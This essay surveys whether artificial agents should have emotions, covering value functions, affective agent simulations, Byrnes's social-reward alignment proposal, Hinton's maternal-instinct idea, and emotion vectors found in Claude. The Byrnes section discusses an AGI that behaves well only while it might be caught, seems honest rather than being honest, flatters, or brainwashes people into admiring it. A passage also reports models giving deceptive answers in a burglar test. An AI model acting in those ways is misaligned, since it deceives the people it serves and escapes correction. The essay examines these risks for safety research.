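In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, compared emotions to a value function in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution gave people emotions that adjust their sense of how well things are going. Many current methods for training language models score an answer only after the model finishes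 it. With a good value function, a model could learn that an approach was failing long before then.

This describes the job well, and probably describes something today's models could do better. The man with the socks is weaker support for it, since his injury may have damaged several abilities. The comparison also doesn't show that a value function has to resemble an emotion. Li and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a system without emotional mechanisms, even though it estimates its chance of winning from any position. They also report the opposite view, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks a machine's predictions of good and bad outcomes would be its emotions. In the terms used here, a value function is closer to affect than to emotion, because it evaluates but doesn't redirect attention or prepare the body.

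Faster machines will still need quick judgements, because the number of possible futures grows much faster than computing speed. The same problem applies to a thousand processors in parallel as to one processor a thousand times faster. More memory helps a little, since the agent can look up what happened in similar situations, but it still has to judge which situations are similar.

### Choosing between unlike activities

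A value function predicts how much reward an activity will bring, but an agent can't use it to compare a game of chess with a conversation unless someone has already put both on one scale. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (Gros, 2021) proposes that emotions make the comparison possible, because people can find nearly any activity satisfying, challenging or boring.

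He illustrates this with a program that chooses its own games. After each game, the program reviews its estimated chance of winning over the course of play. A game was boring if the chance stayed above about 70 percent throughout, challenging if it fell dangerously low at some point, and satisfying if the program won. The program also has a "character", which sets how often it should have each kind of experience, and it divides its time to match those frequencies.

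Suppose Go and chess turn out as follows:

| How the program spends its time | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Go | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| All chess | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Half Go, half chess | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Three-quarters Go, one-quarter chess | 45% | 40% | 15% |

A program whose character is 50, 30 and 20 percent should play the two games equally often. One whose character is 45, 40 and 15 should play Go three times as often as chess. Often no division of time gives an exact match, and the program then looks for the smallest mismatch. Gros measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

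mismatch = Σ *P* log(*P*/*E*)

where *P* is the target share for each kind of experience and *E* is its actual share. The program can also react to a run of bad luck. If six of its last ten games were boring and its target is 20 percent, it is 40 percentage points over, and it can pick something livelier next.

The program never tries to maximize any experience, so the scheme has some of the appeal of homeostatic drives. It also easily handles new activities, because the same three questions apply to them. But Gros describes it as rudimentary and says researchers still have to develop detailed ways of testing it. It doesn't really avoid a common measure either, because the program compares all its options by their effect on a single number, the mismatch.

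More computing power alone can't set a robot's priorities. A computer can predict what will happen if the robot plays chess or cleans the kitchen, but the prediction doesn't settle how much a clean kitchen matters. Parallel processing does reduce the number of choices, because a program that can run a thousand copies of itself may not have to choose between two tasks. The simplest solution is for people to set the priorities, and Gros accepted in 2011 that this is enough for the vast majority of practical uses. Most owners would also prefer it. A hospital, for example, needs a robot that makes easy deliveries however repetitive they are.

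### Simulated agents with hunger, fear and anger

Scheutz and Sloman (2001), in *Affect and Agent Control*, tested whether simple affective states help agents compete. They define affective states broadly. An agent's reading of its energy level is like a belief, because the agent updates it to match the world. If the agent uses the gap between that reading and a target to adjust its behavior, the state is like a desire, and they count it as affective.

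Their agents lived on a flat surface where food appeared at random places. An agent died if it ran out of energy or touched another agent or one of the lethal objects, some of which moved. Those that lived long enough had offspring. Each agent chose its direction by adding two influences:

direction = *a* × (effect of nearby dangers) + *b* × (pull of nearby food)

For reactive agents, *b* was fixed, so they always went for food. For the others, *b* depended on how low their energy was, which Scheutz and Sloman call "hunger". When well fed, these agents tended to avoid food and therefore the rivals gathering around it.

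Scheutz and Sloman first ran each kind alone, starting with five agents, and then put five of each together. The table shows the number of agents alive at the end of a run, averaged over ten runs.

| Lethal objects | Reactive, alone | With hunger, alone | Reactive, mixed | With hunger, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 10 still, 10 moving | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
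| 30 still, 30 moving | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0 | 15.1 |
| 50 still, 50 moving | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

They then let hunger evolve. The link between energy and the pull of food started at a random strength and sometimes changed slightly at birth. With no lethal objects, agents evolved to use the link as hunger in five of ten runs. With 30 of each kind they did so in two, and with 40 or 50 of each they all died, because there was no room for mistakes. In another version, all the agents started out reactive, but a quarter of their offspring had the link. The reactive agents died out in every run.

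The advantage depended heavily on reproduction. When agents could not reproduce, the reactive ones almost always did slightly better. Hunger helped mainly because agents that sometimes ignored food spread out, so their young were born with fewer competitors nearby. It helped less when food was scarce, since an agent that waits until it is hungry may wait too long. When agents needed water as well as food, those with hunger and thirst did better even without reproduction.

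Scheutz's follow-up, *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, added a state closer to an emotion. Near-collisions set off an alarm, and repeated alarms built up an internal activity that faded when the alarms stopped. Mutations determined whether this activity made the agent steer away from obstacles and other agents, which Scheutz labels "fear", or press on towards them, which he labels "anger". After 400 to 500 generations, agents were still alive in 8 of 20 runs. The largest surviving group, with 23 agents, had evolved fear of both obstacles and other agents. But two groups had evolved anger towards other agents, and two had evolved neither state towards anything. With so few groups and mixed results, chance may explain much of the pattern. Scheutz also warns that labelling a state by whether a number passes some threshold is highly problematic.

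The experiments are good evidence that an agent can benefit from letting its internal condition change its responses. They are much weaker evidence about whether it needs emotions, because hunger is a drive and the simulations mainly compared hungry agents with ones that ignored their own energy level. Scheutz and Sloman also found that agents that could plan did worse than theirs in a surprising variety of environments, but they say this needs a great deal more investigation. A warehouse manager could still use the main result, since robots that go to the charger only when their batteries are low will get in each other's way less.

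### Sloman's objection

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist, helped run the hunger experiments but has long denied that intelligence requires emotions. He agrees that an intelligent robot with many motives and limited attention needs interrupts, priorities, and a filter to stop minor concerns from interrupting important work. None of these is an emotion, but a robot that has them can get into emotional states, as he and Monica Croucher argued in 1981.

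In grief, for example, a man whose child has died sits down to work, and thoughts of the child keep interrupting him. His mind gives the loss such a high priority that his filter can't keep these thoughts out, and he can't lower the priority by deciding to. Both mechanisms are useful, but together they stop him from doing anything useful. Sloman compares such states to *thrashing*, in which a computer with too many programs open can spend nearly all its time moving data in and out of memory. Thrashing happens when a useful system is overloaded, even though no part was designed to cause it.

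Sloman also objects to Damasio's argument from brain damage. A flat battery stops a car from starting and silences its horn, but this doesn't show that a car needs a horn to start. Similarly, an injury that impairs both emotion and decision-making may have damaged something that both depend on.

This objection is strong against the usual argument, which infers a need for emotions from a need for interrupts or quick judgements. The computer's keyboard interrupt, the engineer's learning-rate schedule, AlphaGo's estimates and the owner's list of priorities do all four jobs, and nobody would call them emotional. The objection is weaker against ordinary fear. When the hiker hears a crash in the bushes, her attention, her muscles and her view of the hedge all change together, and nothing about this looks like a system breaking down. Sloman allows for such cases, since his claim is about many human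 emotions, not all.

A good reply would have to show that the coordination itself is useful. A researcher could build three agents with the same sensors and the same computing power:

1. One has no interrupts and no adjustable settings.
2. One has interrupts, adjustable settings and a value function, all working separately.
3. One has the same parts, but a single alarm state changes them all together.

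If the third agent beat the second in many environments, including ones the researcher had not designed for it, that would be evidence for emotion as a design. The evidence would be stronger if the advantage remained when both agents got faster. The hunger experiments mostly compared an agent like the first with a slightly better one, so they don't address Sloman's argument.

It may also be true that any agent with limited attention will sometimes be overloaded, so emotions are unavoidable. Sloman would agree. This would give a designer a reason to prepare for such states, perhaps by adding a way to calm the agent down, but no reason to build them in.

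### Recent designs for artificial emotion

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues conclude that whether an AI should have emotions depends on its purpose. They think emotion is unnecessary for narrow tasks and may make the system less objective and efficient, but that highly autonomous systems, or ones that live among people, may need something like it. They recommend mild states, such as a frustration that leads an agent to change its strategy after repeated failures, and a supervising mechanism that switches off any emotion that conflicts with safety goals. They do not want machines to have unregulated anger or fear.

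Li and colleagues offer weaker evidence that emotion improves performance than their conclusion suggests. In one system, tagging memories with emotions raised accuracy from 46.1 to 51.1 percent on one dataset and from 80.0 to 89.3 percent on another. In a second, choosing memories partly by emotional similarity raised a score from 0.375 to 0.500. But the first system's task was to recognise human emotions, and the second's was to play characters with the right personality. Information about emotions should help with tasks like these, so the gains are weak evidence that it would help a robot plan a route. Li and colleagues also find no existing version of the supervising mechanism they recommend, and no standard way to measure whether an emotional component helps.

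Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, asks whether a machine can have emotion-like control without the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. His design combines two sources of guidance. One is the agent's current needs. The other is a store of past episodes, each with a tag for how it felt and how well it turned out. At each step, the agent does the following:

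1. It puts its situation into a broad category, such as "moderately crowded".
2. It works out which needs are unmet, and how urgent they are.
3. It finds past episodes in the same category and averages their tags.
4. It combines the two into one affective state and uses that to weigh general policies, such as seeking company, avoiding it, fleeing or resting.
5. It turns these preferences into a specific action, such as moving to the right.
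6. It checks whether its needs are better met, and stores the result.

The third step works much like Damasio's markers. The agent gets a hunch that avoiding crowds tends to work, but it can't look up the episodes behind the hunch. Its affective state includes an arousal value that controls how decisively it chooses. The design therefore uses one set of signals for versions of both quick valuation and global adjustment.

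Borotschnig then adds four restrictions. The design has no shared workspace that lets many parts of the system use the same information. It doesn't represent its own internal states, so it can be in a fear-like state but can't represent that it is afraid. It doesn't build a life story out of its episodes. Any learning stays inside separate modules. He describes a simple hand-built agent that meets all four restrictions and still has every part of the emotion-like design.

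This shows that the two can be separated in theory. Borotschnig's restrictions target *access consciousness*, meaning information available throughout a mind for reasoning, reporting and acting, and he doesn't claim that such an agent would certainly lack consciousness. Whether the agent could feel anything is a further question, and the one that matters for Metzinger's worry about artificial suffering. If these theories are roughly right, though, a designer could get some of the benefits of emotion at a lower risk.

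The restrictions would be hard to keep in a more capable agent. Borotschnig expects the need for long-term planning and coordination to push designers towards shared workspaces and life stories. In his view, training all parts of a system together departs furthest from his limits on learning. Developers train large language models that way, and the models learn to represent emotions from human text without anyone designing those representations for the jobs described here. His proposal therefore suits a simple machine with a few fixed needs, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, far better than an assistant built on a language model.

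## Anger, sympathy, approval and parental care

Unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, an assistant that negotiates, gives advice or works alongside people has to deal with others, as our ancestors did. Anger made our ancestors risky to cheat, sympathy and a wish for approval made them better company, and parental love kept their children alive. A designer may want some of these effects in a machine, but may be able to get them without giving it the motives.

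### How an AI might reinvent hitting back

If someone punches a man in the nose, he will probably want to punch back. His heart races and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined someone punching a young AI that had no such instinct, and worked out what it would have to understand before it could think of hitting back:

1. A fist has hit its nose, and this could happen again. The obvious remedy is to stand somewhere else.
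2. The man aimed the punch, so next time his fist will follow the AI to wherever it stands.
3. He had a reason. The AI may ask him whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. On learning that it shouldn't, it may ask him to stop wanting to punch it.
4. He wanted to hurt the AI in particular.
5. His aims are opposed to the AI's, like those of an opponent at chess.
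6. People who expect a punch in return throw fewer punches, so hitting him could prevent later attacks by him or by anyone watching.
7. This benefit is worth more than whatever hitting him costs.

The fourth step is harder than it looks. Suppose an attacker removes a gigabyte of memory from an AI that controls a city's traffic. The AI can work out that congestion will get worse, but it has no special reason to think the attacker was after the AI rather than the memory or the traffic. People instantly infer that an attacker is after them because so many of their instincts are about persons, including themselves.

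The last step would usually fail, because a crowd that saw a machine hit a human might demand the machine's destruction. Yudkowsky suggests that one of the programmers should punch the attacker instead, which deters people just as well.

A modern language model would not have to invent the idea of retaliation, since its training data includes many stories in which people retaliate. Yudkowsky allowed for that, but his main point is that an AI can know retaliation is sometimes useful without wanting it, and will then retaliate only when doing so serves its other goals.

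He also considered whether such an AI would turn retaliation into a reflex to save time. Human nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, too slowly for a person in a fight to reason from scratch, and the instinct evolved long before the reasoning. A processor that performs two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning almost instantly. He guessed that a reflex would make the AI's response 0.01 percent faster, or perhaps 1 percent, but would sometimes make it retaliate when this harmed its real goals. He concluded that the AI would almost certainly not adopt the reflex.

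### Anger as a commitment

A reflex may have benefits besides speed. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that people can gain from being unable to stop themselves, as long as others know they can't.

In one of his examples, Smith would like to steal a $200 briefcase from Jones. To get it back, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones always does whatever pays best, he can safely take the briefcase. If he knows that Jones would be furious and go to court anyway, he leaves it alone. Because Jones is willing to lose $100 on principle, he keeps his briefcase and never has to lose the money.

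Promises have the same problem. Thomas Schelling, whose work Frank built on, described a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to. They would both be better off if he believed her, but once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word. If he could tell that breaking a promise would make her feel terrible, he could let her go. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank as arguing that guilt restrains people when cheating would benefit them, and that anger makes them punish cheats when doing so would not.

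*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment on angry threats. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and a second could accept the split or destroy the whole dollar. Before the proposal, the second player, who was really an actress, sent a written demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70 percent, people offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. Her expression made no difference when she demanded half, presumably because people already believed she would reject less than half.

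This supports Frank's claim that anger makes doubtful threats more believable. But the angry face came from a trained actress, so people can't reliably tell a real commitment from a performance. The problem would be worse for robots because a screen can easily show any face, so people would soon learn to ignore a robot's scowl.

Frank's theory also has a conceptual weakness. Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue in *Emotions as Strategic Signals* that it relies on David Gauthier's idea of *constrained maximisation*, which says that a rational person can resolve to cooperate with others who have made the same resolution, and keep to it even when cheating would benefit her. Critics reply that a rational person would drop the resolution as soon as cheating benefited her. If she keeps to it because cheating would make her feel awful, then cheating isn't in her interest and she isn't constraining herself.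 *Credible Threats* (2025) takes roughly this second view, attributing a threat's credibility to the threatener's anger and frustration, which depend partly on her beliefs. The choice between these descriptions hardly matters to a designer, because Smith leaves the briefcase alone either way.

### Commitments without emotion

People have other ways to commit themselves. Reed and DeScioli mention a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows his army can't retreat, and a merchant who signs a contract that lets a court punish him if he doesn't repay a loan. The owner of a fleet of delivery robots could pay a law firm in advance to prosecute every theft, whatever the parcel was worth. The robots would then be as well protected as Jones's briefcase, without having to get angry.

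Software agents can also read each other's decision rules directly, which people can't do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One of these games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A player could submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat". If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting something else.

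This works for short programs, but nobody can tell what a large neural network will do by reading its parameters, and a company could publish one program while running another. Contracts and deposits therefore seem more practical for now. A machine's owner could leave $1,000 with a bank and lose it if the machine broke a promise.

Commitments to carry out threats are more dangerous than commitments to keep promises. If two bargaining programs are both committed to rejecting anything below 70 percent, neither gets anything. Angry people often calm down in time to avoid this, but a program might not. So although Frank identifies a benefit that Yudkowsky left out of his comparison, it isn't much of a reason to build an angry machine. A company can instead make its robots' promises credible and theft unprofitable through arrangements that people can inspect and cancel.

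### Byrnes's four social rewards

Sympathy is harder to replace with a contract, because no contract covers every way of harming someone. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, asks how a designer might build something like sympathy into a brain-like AGI. He assumes that researchers already know how to make such a system intelligent, that it pursues its rewards with no concern for people, and that the programmers want advice on a better reward function. He starts from human drives because they sometimes lead to compassion and honesty, but he does not want to copy them all. The same drives might lead to different behaviour in an AGI, which would not grow up in a human body or culture, and there is no need to reproduce traits such as teenage angst.

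He concentrates on four rewards. Each depends on what the agent thinks another person is feeling.

| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What they feel in general** | *Sympathy Reward*: their pleasure is rewarding and their suffering is unpleasant | *Schadenfreude Reward*: their suffering is rewarding and their pleasure is unpleasant |
| **What they feel about the agent** | *Approval Reward*: their liking and admiration are rewarding | *Provocation Reward*: their annoyance is rewarding, which leads to picking fights |

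For example, a woman buys a friend a concert ticket. Seeing her friend enjoy the music gives her Sympathy Reward, and seeing that her friend is grateful gives her Approval Reward. In time she learns to imagine how people she admires would see her, even when they aren't there. Byrnes thinks this is how people develop pride and a sense of what kind of person they are.

He wants both friendly rewards because Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous. A powerful agent that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward works against this by making the agent want to respect people's preferences and follow their norms.

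Byrnes would leave out the two rewards that apply to enemies. In his theory, the brain's sympathy circuit has a setting that marks people as friends or enemies, and a designer could permanently set it to "friend". An AGI without spite could still stand up to a bully, because it would sympathise with the victims and could work out that the bully needs stopping. However, people may understand others' feelings partly by briefly having those feelings themselves, so an AGI without any spite might fail to understand spiteful people. Byrnes suggests that it may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or some other way of recognising the emotion.

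He sees no use for many other human drives, including play, loneliness, love, lust and a wish to be feared, in making an AGI safe.

### What the design needs

To build the two friendly rewards, Byrnes thinks a designer needs three ingredients:

1. The AGI needs concepts that match human emotions, and the reward function needs some way to detect when those concepts are active. The AGI could have similar emotions and learn to recognise them in others. Alternatively, it could watch a great many videos of people, and programmers could then search its network for the concepts it had formed. Programmers could also try to write the concepts by hand, but Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, since the hard part is how the concepts connect to everything else.
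2. The AGI has to use these concepts when it thinks about people. Detectors for human faces and voices could tell the system when it is paying attention to a person, and a small reward could encourage it to do so.
3. Those thoughts have to produce the rewards. Videos are enough for Sympathy Reward. For Approval Reward, the AGI has to deal with live people who react to what it does, and the designer can choose whose approval counts.

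Byrnes leans towards searching the network for emotion concepts. Suppose the programmers do this and label some of the AGI's thoughts as "this person is happy". If they keep updating the labels automatically, the AGI may eventually find situations that trigger the label without making anyone happy. If they stop updating them, the AGI's ideas will change as it learns, and the old labels may come to mean something else. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable and tentatively prefers to keep updating.

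### Three ways it could go wrong

The AGI might sympathise with the wrong things. If its idea of a person is too narrow, it could be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria. If the idea is too broad, it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. What people sympathise with also changes. Someone may ignore bees for years, then start to care about them after reading a blog post. People also have a motive to sympathise with fewer others, because sympathy for someone who is suffering is unpleasant. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive, so good face detectors would not be enough to keep it caring about people.

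A second danger is that an AGI's good conduct might depend on the chance of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A far more capable AGI might be certain that nobody would find out. It might also want admiration so much that it brainwashed people into admiring it.

Against this, Byrnes notices that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but doesn't much mind annoying people by disagreeing with them. He concludes that his main motive is pride in being honest, which doesn't depend on getting caught. This is thin evidence about an AGI, since he is describing only himself and calls himself neurotic, but it suggests that a designer should aim for the same kind of motive. An AGI that learns to please a particular person will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest,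 because seeming honest earns the immediate reaction. Byrnes would rather give the AGI a strong dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. He thinks people with these traits often come to admire others who share them, and so become proud of their own honesty and clarity. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him.

The third danger is that one desire might override the rest. Byrnes answers that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful and safe. A simple model shows why choosing an intermediate strength may not be enough. Suppose an agent scores each plan as *w* × pleasure + pride, where *w* is the strength of its sympathy.

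| Plan | Pleasure | Pride | Score when *w* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let people live normal lives | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Put everyone on heroin | 100 | −50 | 0 |
| Put everyone on a far stronger drug | 1,000 | −50 | 450 |

With *w* at 0.5, the agent leaves people alone until it invents the stronger drug. To be safe after that, *w* would have to be below about 0.07, which would leave the agent with very little sympathy in ordinary life. The safe range shrinks as the agent becomes more capable, unless its pride falls further for worse plans. Byrnes expects a far-sighted AGI to notice that it is drifting towards something it would be ashamed of, but he accepts that finding the right balance is an unsolved problem.

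### Byrnes's doubt about his own plan

Byrnes says someone who understood algorithms but knew nothing about humans would never propose this design. It combines rewards for other people's feelings with a separate dislike of confusion, and relies on the two interacting in a way he doesn't fully understand. He thinks it would be surprising if the best plan happened to imitate biology. One advantage of following the human pattern is that designers can use experience with people to anticipate failures. But he would like a general theory that includes the human design as only one example, so researchers could look for better ones. He currently prefers the AGI he describes to the other options, although he expects it to fail.

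One commenter proposed making AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment for honest work to a risky attempt to seize power, whatever their other goals. Byrnes replied that honest advice can be risky too, because people may reject it. When people can't check whether advice is good, telling them what they want to hear may be the safest way to get paid.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

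At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers try to give advanced AI something like maternal instincts. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known people warning about AI. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. In a later talk in Toronto, which BetaKit reported, he said people should think of AIs as mothers and themselves as the babies, and that AIs should care more about people than about themselves. He called this the best he could do so far. He was still making the comparison in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

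The proposal has an advantage over relying on control. A mother who could switch off her love for her baby would usually refuse, because she would know the baby might then come to harm. Hinton expects a caring AI that could rewrite its own programming to refuse to stop caring for the same reason.

But a baby can influence its mother only because she already cares. She finds its crying very hard to ignore, while the same noise from a car alarm would only annoy her. The comparison shows that a more capable agent can look after a weaker one for years, but not how to make an agent care. The baby's control is also limited, since it can get its mother out of bed at night but can't choose where the family lives. Children grow up and make their own decisions, but in Hinton's comparison humanity never would. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same Las Vegas conference, disagreed with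 Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Another objection is that maternal care evolved for kin. William Hamilton's rule says that selection favours a gene for helping when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the one it helps, and *r* is how closely they are related. Both *B* and *C* are measured in offspring. For a mother and child *r* is 1/2, so care evolves when it does the child more than twice as much good as it costs her. For a machine and a human there is no such relationship.

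The proposal is still possible, since a designer can copy a mechanism without repeating its history, and people love adopted children. But selection also maintains maternal care in animals. A mutation that makes a mother indifferent tends to disappear, because her young die. If an AI's care for people weakened, nothing would automatically remove that AI, and customers might not notice the change.

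The parental instinct also fails in ways that matter for AI. Some mothers neglect or abuse their children, and in many species mothers abandon or kill their young when food is short. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times her own size because her instinct responds to a begging mouth in her nest, whether or not it belongs to her own chick. A mother bear's devotion to her cubs makes her extremely dangerous to a hiker who walks between her and them. An AI that felt this way about its owner's family could be a threat to everyone else.

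Nobody knows how to give an AI a maternal instinct. IBTimes UK points out that the proposal is still theoretical and that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first. Some of the biology is surprisingly simple. In 2014 Catherine Dulac and colleagues found a small group of nerve cells in the mouse brain that controls much of parenting. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, but they groomed them when the researchers activated these cells. Copying the cells' function would not be enough, though, because activating them works only in a brain that can already recognise and groom a pup. Byrnes thinks the engineering principles behind love are much the same as those behind Sympathy and Approval Reward. If he is right, a designer trying to build maternal instincts would face most of the problems that his own plan faces.

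Yann LeCun responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of one LeCun had advocated for years. LeCun wants AI systems to be built so that they can pursue only the goals people give them, within limits the systems can't remove. He suggested submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important limits, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over. He compared these limits to animal instincts. Hinton's version relies on care instead of obedience, and the two can conflict, as when a depressed man asks a machine to help him hurt himself. LeCun's plan also assumes that someone can define empathy precisely enough to build it in, which is much harder than specifying a rule against running people over.

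### Attempts to build empathy

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that a machine that can predict people's feelings without sharing them would resemble a sociopath. They wanted the vulnerable machines that Man and Damasio had proposed to treat harm to people partly as harm to themselves.

In 2024, Yoshida and Man tested a simple version of sympathy in simulated agents with homeostatic drives. In one condition, an agent could observe how its partner was doing. In another, the partner's distress also lowered the agent's own well-being. In three small simulated worlds, agents helped each other only when their well-being was linked in this way.

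The result is a useful warning that understanding someone's needs doesn't by itself produce a wish to meet them. The success of the linked agents is less surprising, because an agent that is hurt by its partner's distress benefits from helping. A more capable agent could find another way to stop the hurt, such as breaking the link or avoiding its partner, as people do when they cross the street to avoid a beggar.

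Also in 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried a related approach with language models, training them so that their internal activity was more alike when they processed statements about themselves and statements about someone else. In one test, a model had to say where it would send a burglar who wanted to steal something valuable. After the training, one small model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 percent to 17.2 percent, and the rates of two larger models fell from 100 percent to 9.3 and 2.7 percent. These are large changes, but the test measured honesty, not concern for anyone's welfare. Most people would also lie to the burglar, and an empathetic person would have an especially good reason to, because the theft would hurt the owner.

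### Whether nature has solved the problem already

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues more broadly that AI designers can learn from biology. Genes are far simpler and slower than brains, yet for more than 500 million years they have built brains whose behaviour mostly helps the genes to spread. People who want to keep much more intelligent machines working for them face a similar problem. Miller notes that evolution relied on many specialised motives, and suggests that designers should also divide up their problem. Protecting an AI from hackers might resemble an immune system, for example, while a household robot that looks after children might borrow from animals that help raise each other's young.

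Miller also draws a pessimistic lesson. The animals alive today are the rare successes, and an immense number of others died because their brains rewarded the wrong things. AI developers can't tolerate that many failures. This last inference is weaker than it seems, because evolution solves even easy problems by trial and error. The deaths are therefore very little evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer.

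A bigger difficulty is that for nearly all of those 500 million years, no animal knew it had genes, let alone how to change them. Humans have only recently learned to edit theirs. People who build a superintelligent machine would be dealing from the start with something that could understand and change its own design, so the genes' long record of success is weak evidence that they would succeed too.

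### Does the origin of human values count against them?

All of these proposals depend on at least some human values being worth giving to a machine. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider a reason to doubt this. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of an *evolutionary debunking argument* claim that natural selection acted like this pill, giving us whatever values helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

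Some versions of this argument apply only to certain values. Philosophers have used them against the beliefs that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that humans matter more than other animals. Other versions apply to all moral values. If one of those succeeded, nobody could say which values an AI should have. Even a plan to give it "the correct values, whatever they are" would rely on a moral judgement that evolution had shaped.

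Dale and Saad think these sweeping arguments are the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up nearly everything one believes about right and wrong. The narrower arguments seem to support some of Byrnes's choices. If our pleasure in an enemy's suffering exists only because it helped our ancestors win fights, we have a reason to leave it out of a machine. But sympathy for a friend and a mother's love also evolved, so if an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a motive, it would discredit these too. A designer needs some further reason to keep sympathy and drop spite, and the obvious one is that sympathy tends to make people's lives better and spite tends to make them worse.

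The arguments have less force if moral facts depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. It would be odd to say that evolution had misled us about table manners. Dale and Saad warn that some values would still be vulnerable, because people who learned where an attitude came from might decide to give it up, and on this view their decision could change what is right.

Dale and Saad also point out that a capable AI could meet these arguments after its release and change its values in response. Hiding the arguments from it probably wouldn't work, since it could find them online or think of them itself. Teaching it to accept some of them is risky, because an AI that learned to reject favouritism towards its own group might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and families. They therefore prefer an AI that changes its values too little to one that changes them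 too much, because people can correct the first kind later.

They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the others. To test this, they propose giving three copies of a language model different moral theories, showing them made-up evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad, and asking them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. The method depends on inaction being the safer choice, so they concede that it would be a poor fit for a self-driving car on a highway.

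## Emotions that language models learned from human text

Byrnes and Hinton both imagine a machine without human emotions and ask how to give it some. Developers of language models have a different problem, because their models have already learned something like human emotions by predicting human writing. Nobody designed these emotions, and natural selection didn't produce them in the models.

### Animals and ghosts

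The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, described this difference in October 2025. Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes his claim that current research on language models is "not about building animals" but "about summoning ghosts". A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built much of that ability into its genes, whereas a language model gets its abilities by imitating what people have written. Karpathy suggested that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

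Zebras feel fear because it helped their ancestors escape lions, whereas a language model represents fear because doing so helps it predict text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) points out that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Gradient descent strengthens any representation of an emotion that improves these predictions, even if the emotion would be useless or harmful to the model.

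A language model's training text covers the full range of human reactions to failure, from being crushed by it to barely noticing it, and the model learns to predict them all, whether or not they are useful. Borotschnig instead designed his agent's emotions, giving every part of the agent a function.

Developers then train the model to write the replies of one character, a helpful assistant. They can't specify how this character should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. The result doesn't always suit a machine. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote that it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

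Karpathy's comparison with planes doesn't account for the emotions that language models may have learned from human text. Engineers never trained planes on recordings of birds, so they didn't have to check whether the planes had learned birds' fears.

### Finding emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to particular emotions:

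1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or its direct synonyms.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
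5. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each emotion is an *emotion vector*, a direction in the space of possible activations. The more closely the model's activations point in that direction, the higher the reading for that emotion.

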